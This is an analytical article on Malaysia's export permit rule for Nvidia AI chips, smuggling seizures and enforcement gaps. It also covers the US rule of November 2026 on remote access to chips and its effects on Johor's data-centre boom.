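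The most specific public allegation about Malaysia, which does not involve smuggling, is that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The New York Times reported this, according to Tan. If the report is accurate, the arrangement's legality under American law depends on who really bought the chips. For years a Southeast Asian company could generally buy Nvidia servers and rent time on them to Chinese customers without a US licence. But since 2023 the United States has required a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer takes delivery abroad. Prosecutors might therefore argue that a cloud company was only a front for a Chinese buyer. The new US licence rule of November 2026 restricts the rental business itself.

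Malaysia's permit rule does not apply to that allegation, because the chips could have served Alibaba without leaving Johor. Even if American investigators prove everything the Times reported, they would still have to show that servers physically left Malaysia after 14 July 2025 to establish a breach of the rule. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so most of the group's chips had probably arrived by then, but they could have left at any time since.

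### A border rule without import records

MITI's promise to check for re-exports is hard to keep. Officials would need to know which chips entered Malaysia, who bought them and whether they are still there, and the permit system records none of this.

Johari admitted the problem in parliament on 1 December 2026, asking how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He said the government had proposed that Washington "give us a list", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He was talking about the new American rules, but the permit rule has the same weakness.

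The request is sensible, though it is the reverse of the one Zafrul reported from Washington in March 2025. Import declarations give a tariff code and a value, which generally do not distinguish an AI server from other powerful computers. Nvidia and the server makers know much more about their customers, and the Commerce Department can demand their records, as it did in the Megaspeed investigation. A list of buyers would still be only a start, because servers often pass through distributors and the first Malaysian buyer may not be the final one.

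Johari's proposed data-centre law could close part of this gap. When he raised it on 12 November, he said Malaysia had to make sure restricted chips are imported for domestic use and not for re-export. In October the economy ministry had already said that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, mainly to deal with energy and water use, would go to cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). It isn't clear whether Johari wants to add chip monitoring to that bill or write a separate one. Either way, Malaysia is unlikely to have a working system soon.

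Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes a plan to catch chip smugglers by checking data centers' electricity use. An operator that declares 10,000 chips should use roughly as much electricity as 10,000 chips need, so a much lower bill suggests that some are missing. The article says this probably wouldn't work without physical audits, because the power that chips draw varies so much in practice.

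The method might expose a data centre that exists mostly on paper, like the supposed buyer in the Singapore case. It would be far less useful for detecting smaller losses. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so removing 30 such servers, the number customs seized in October, would cut power use by about 300 kilowatts. That is 0.6% of the load at a 50-megawatt site, and ordinary changes in workload would hide it. Metering also can't show who is renting the chips or detect servers that only pass through the airport.

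### Has the rule worked?

The case for the rule is that customs has used it. Before July 2025, Nvidia servers in transit ordinarily needed no permit. In 2026 customs officers twice stopped large shipments, citing the missing permit both times. The false descriptions also suggest that the smugglers saw Malaysian controls as an obstacle. But officers might have seized the servers even without the rule, since a false declaration can be an offence whatever the cargo.

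The counterargument is that nobody knows what the officers missed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand because the estimate relies on press reports and other indirect evidence. It covers all smuggling routes and predates the rule.

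If each of the 102 seized servers held eight chips, a common number, customs took about 800 chips. That is 0.6% of the median estimate for a year and 8% of the lowest. The comparison is crude because the years differ and Malaysia's share of the traffic is unknown. But two seizures of this size would have seriously reduced China's supply only if the flow were much smaller than the median estimate or Malaysia's share were very small.

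It is also discouraging that, four months after losing 72 servers, the syndicate apparently sent 30 costlier ones through the same zone of the same airport under almost the same description. If a smuggler can sell a server in China for 50% more than it cost, each delivery earns half the server's cost and each seizure loses all of it, so the business breaks even when customs catches one shipment in three. A syndicate that carried on presumably expected customs to catch a smaller share than that, though it may have been wrong. Customs described five attempts, and if there were no others, customs has an excellent record.

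The seizures are good evidence that the rule gives customs a power it can use, but they do little to show that it has stopped diversion. Smugglers used the airport repeatedly, so some shipments probably got through. Smugglers may also have moved elsewhere. Taiwan suspects that Nvidia chips have reached China through Japan, according to another headline in The Straits Times. A fall in traffic through Malaysia would help Washington less if the traffic shifted to other countries.

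Inspection figures would help most in estimating how much diversion occurs. If customs found two bad shipments among 2,000 server shipments opened at random, smuggling through the airport is probably rare, but if it found two among ten, smuggling is probably common. If officers acted on tip-offs, the seizures would reflect what informants reported more than how much was smuggled. MITI's count of permit applications, approvals and refusals would show whether legitimate exporters are using the system. A sharp fall in declared server exports after July 2025, without a matching number of permits, would suggest that some exporters had begun to mislabel their goods.

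None of that would account for chips that companies imported for data centres and later moved. To trace those, investigators would have to check the serial numbers in manufacturers' sales records against the servers in Malaysian racks. MITI's officials already visit data centres, and with the list Johari has requested, they would know what to look for.

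## What do the chip rules mean for Malaysia's data-centre boom?

Malaysia's permit rule has had little visible effect on the country's data centres because it applies to chips leaving the country rather than chips used there. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 matters far more to them. It requires a US licence for most advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. By industry estimates, about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

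### Approved and built

In 2021 Malaysia approved about RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment, or 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9% of all approved investment, Teoh reported. Data-centre approvals from 2021 to mid-2026 totalled RM385.7 billion, with about a quarter coming in the last six months. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the investment since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion.

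According to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, MIDA recorded RM123.5 billion of approved investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, across 86 projects. That was 35.2% of all approved investment. Subtracting the first-half figure leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half. If both figures count the same kinds of project, approvals had slowed before the United States acted. But one quarter is weak evidence, because a few large projects can change the total a lot.

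Approved investment is money that companies have told the government they plan to spend, often over many years. Malaysia had approved 117 data centres by November 2026, but only 55 were operating. Johari, the trade minister, told reporters on 4 November that the 117 would together need up to 23,500 megawatts of electricity. The industry estimates current capacity at 1,400 megawatts, about 6% of that.

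Much of the difference may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, now in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that operators sign up for more electricity than their current customers need so that they can fix the price early. The potential profit can exceed the penalty for not using the power.

### Why Johor

Johor, Peninsular Malaysia's southernmost state, is the country's main data-centre hub. Singapore, across a narrow strait, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and has allowed only a few since 2022. Johor had more land and electricity at lower prices, and it is close enough that customers in Singapore notice no delay when using its servers.

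MITI and MIDA promoted the boom while Zafrul was trade minister. MIDA could let operators set their spending on buildings and equipment against their taxable income under its Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle each announced investments of US$2 billion or more in 2023 and 2024. Malaysia approved roughly RM290 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and the end of 2025, most of it probably during Zafrul's term.

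Malaysia's light rules on importing and using the chips suited a region that wanted business from both the United States and China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of South-east Asia's appeal to its professed neutrality, which meant American computing technology could meet Chinese demand there.

### Why Chinese companies rent in Malaysia

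A seller needs a US licence to supply H100s to a Chinese AI developer, even if the chips will be installed outside China, such as in Johor. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips, keep them in Johor and rent them to a developer in Beijing. The developer would upload its data and program, use the chips for weeks to train a model, and download the result. Malaysia's permit rule doesn't apply either, because no chip crosses the border.

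According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that giant data centres from Johor to Senawang, a town south of Kuala Lumpur, had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Teoh cites unnamed industry sources for the estimate that half of the 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market. Nobody can check the estimate against official records, because operators don't have to report their customers.

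Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. If every partner sold as much to Chinese customers as Nvidia allows, the result would be close to the industry's estimate. But the limit applies only to those partners, and some of the Chinese business in Malaysia is social media and online shopping, which need fewer advanced chips. If H100 servers used all 700 megawatts, that would be enough to power somewhat more than 400,000 chips after allowing for cooling. The number serving Chinese customers is probably well below that.

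### The American rule of November 2026

BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on publication three days later. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS announce that others wrote its rule. Malaysian officials who ask BIS to explain the rule may therefore be asking an agency that did not decide its wording.

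The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds two licence requirements, the first of which depends on where the chips go. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, including sales between two Malaysian companies, which the Malaysian directive does not cover. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the shipments are reported to BIS, which Stan says must be done monthly.

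The second requirement applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide these applications case by case. The requirement covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a middleman. An operator that later takes on such customers must get a licence at that point. The exclusion for American companies appears only in the first requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor would apparently still need a licence to rent large numbers of chips to a Chinese developer.

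"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of processing speed that Malaysia's directive also uses. At the usual figures, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could give Chinese customers up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so the limit for that chip is about 333.

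These numbers are small for the industry. The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw just under one megawatt, while a single large site in Johor can draw 50 megawatts or more. Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the licence requirement. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", or sites that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A small Chinese company could still rent a few servers, but almost any data centre that Chinese developers use to train leading models would need a licence.

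The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This could protect a good deal of Chinese business in Malaysia, though operators will have to know what their customers are running.

The table compares the Malaysian and American rules in some typical cases.

| Case | Malaysian permit rule | US rule since 19 November 2026 |
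| --- | --- | --- |
| A Malaysian cloud company imports H100s for local customers | Does not apply | Licence needed |
| An American company brings H100s to its own data centre in Johor for its own use | Does not apply | No licence, if the shipment is reported |
| One Malaysian company sells H100s to another | Does not apply | Licence needed |
| An operator in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Does not apply | Licence needed |
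| A trader in Penang ships H100s to an Indonesian company | Notice to MITI, and possibly a permit | Licence needed |

Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Under that wording they risk losing their supply of new chips, but they are not plainly required to switch off the old ones. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore have to defend its past business as well as apply for permission to continue it.

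BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it four weeks to change the rule before the deadline for existing suppliers. Most operators will therefore have to prepare their applications under the current text.

### Banks, shares and empty halls

The first signs of damage came before the rule. On 13 November, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. The bankers were anonymous, and it's unclear whether they meant half by number or by value, but their explanation is plausible. One said that operators insist demand still exceeds supply, but that an operator that can't import chips has no computing power to sell. Lenders also fear that the US will investigate a borrower, after which "no lender will touch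 you".

The lenders can now read in the rule what needs a licence, but they still don't know how often BIS will grant one.

YTL Power, whose parent YTL is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the trading week that began on 10 November. The fall is poor evidence of what the rule will cost, because it came before the rule, when investors were trying to work out how much of YTL's business depended on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation. YTL Power denied that its Johor data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and called the reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue", according to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026).

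A better test came on 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule. Shares in MN Holdings, a contractor that builds power connections for data centres, fell as much as 19.35%, to RM2.71, according to The Edge Malaysia figures cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). This may overstate the day's loss, since it was the lowest price at the time of the report. But a contractor earns its money from new construction, so the fall suggests that investors expected fewer new projects as well as trouble at existing ones.

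Money for China-related projects has become scarce elsewhere too. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said that capital markets and the supply chain were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He thought developers might struggle to raise money if most of their customers were Chinese or they couldn't show how they would meet the American requirements. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also singles out projects that rely on Chinese demand, in an industry that already faced doubts about financing and returns.

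The gloomiest forecast comes from the former project manager in Shanghai, who said that up to half of the capacity operators have signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators had reserved about half of such capacity for Chinese clients. His forecast therefore amounts to operators losing nearly all their Chinese business and finding no other clients to replace it, so it is closer to a worst case than a likely outcome.

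Other analysts expect a shift towards American tenants. The rule encourages this because an American company can bring chips to Johor without the licence that a Malaysian or Chinese company would need. A Malaysian company that rents out buildings with power and cooling could let an empty hall to an American tenant that brings its own servers. A Malaysian company that buys chips and rents out computing power is worse off because it needs a licence for new chips whoever its customers are. The rule may therefore push Malaysian companies towards renting out buildings and leave more of the cloud business to American companies.

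American companies do want data-centre space in Malaysia. Anwar cited a US$15 billion Google project on 1 December, and MIDA named the United States as the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, against roughly RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. (MIDA's figures appear to cover all industries.) However, Washington has a separate plan to discourage American companies from building data centres abroad. If it goes ahead, Malaysia could lose Chinese customers because of the American chip rules and also lose the American companies most likely to replace them. Congress may add to the uncertainty. Wen notes that lawmakers are trying to include further export controls in the annual defence bill.

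The safest projects are probably those that American companies are building for their own use, followed by data centres with many kinds of customer. Sites planned mainly for Chinese AI developers are the most likely to be delayed or cancelled.

### What the governments want

Washington argues that a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can use the same chips over a network. BIS argues in the rule that rented computing power can train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule for closing a loophole and said that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

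The licence for chips going to Malaysia reflects a different concern, that the chips will be physically moved to China. Nanos and colleagues write that, by their data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is more than Malaysia's total estimated data-centre capacity, though the figure is not specific to any one route.

The argument about remote access is strong for training, because a model trained in Johor is as useful in Beijing as one trained in China. But renting also helped Washington, because the chips stayed in a country where American officials could ask for inspections and an operator could cut off a customer at once. Parekh argues that the US government chose this system, and for good reasons. Closing the legal route may also make smuggling more profitable. A Malaysian company that loses its Chinese tenants will own thousands of idle chips that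 buyers in China badly want, and the Malaysian permit rule will then matter more than it did while the chips were rented out.

MITI, under Johari, has been cautious. It says data centres in Malaysia must comply with the American rules, but it wants those rules to be clear, particularly on services for third parties. This is a reasonable request, since Malaysian companies have until February to apply. Malaysia also has reason to avoid open defiance, because BIS warns in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and further limits on chips.

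Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. But it would not accept anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila. He compared the condition to a Saudi investor requiring oil produced in Malaysia to be processed in Saudi Arabia, and said Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

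This is a poor description of the November rule. BIS's summary of it and Morrison Foerster's briefing mention no requirement that chips made in Malaysia go only to the United States. The rule's special treatment of American companies makes it easier for them to receive advanced chips in Malaysia. The part on chip production does affect Malaysia's packaging plants, which put finished chips into their protective casings, but it does not direct exports to any one country. It gives the plants fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip when the designer comes from a country that faces a licence requirement.

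Anwar may have been describing a demand from the wider trade talks, since he spoke of where "the negotiations with the US currently stand" and of existing agreements. He may also have mixed the two subjects. Either way, he did not say what Malaysia thinks of the licence for renting computing power to Chinese companies, which is the part that matters most to Johor. His refusal to accept limits on Chinese investors would not remove that requirement, because BIS applies it to the chips under American law, whether or not Malaysia consents.
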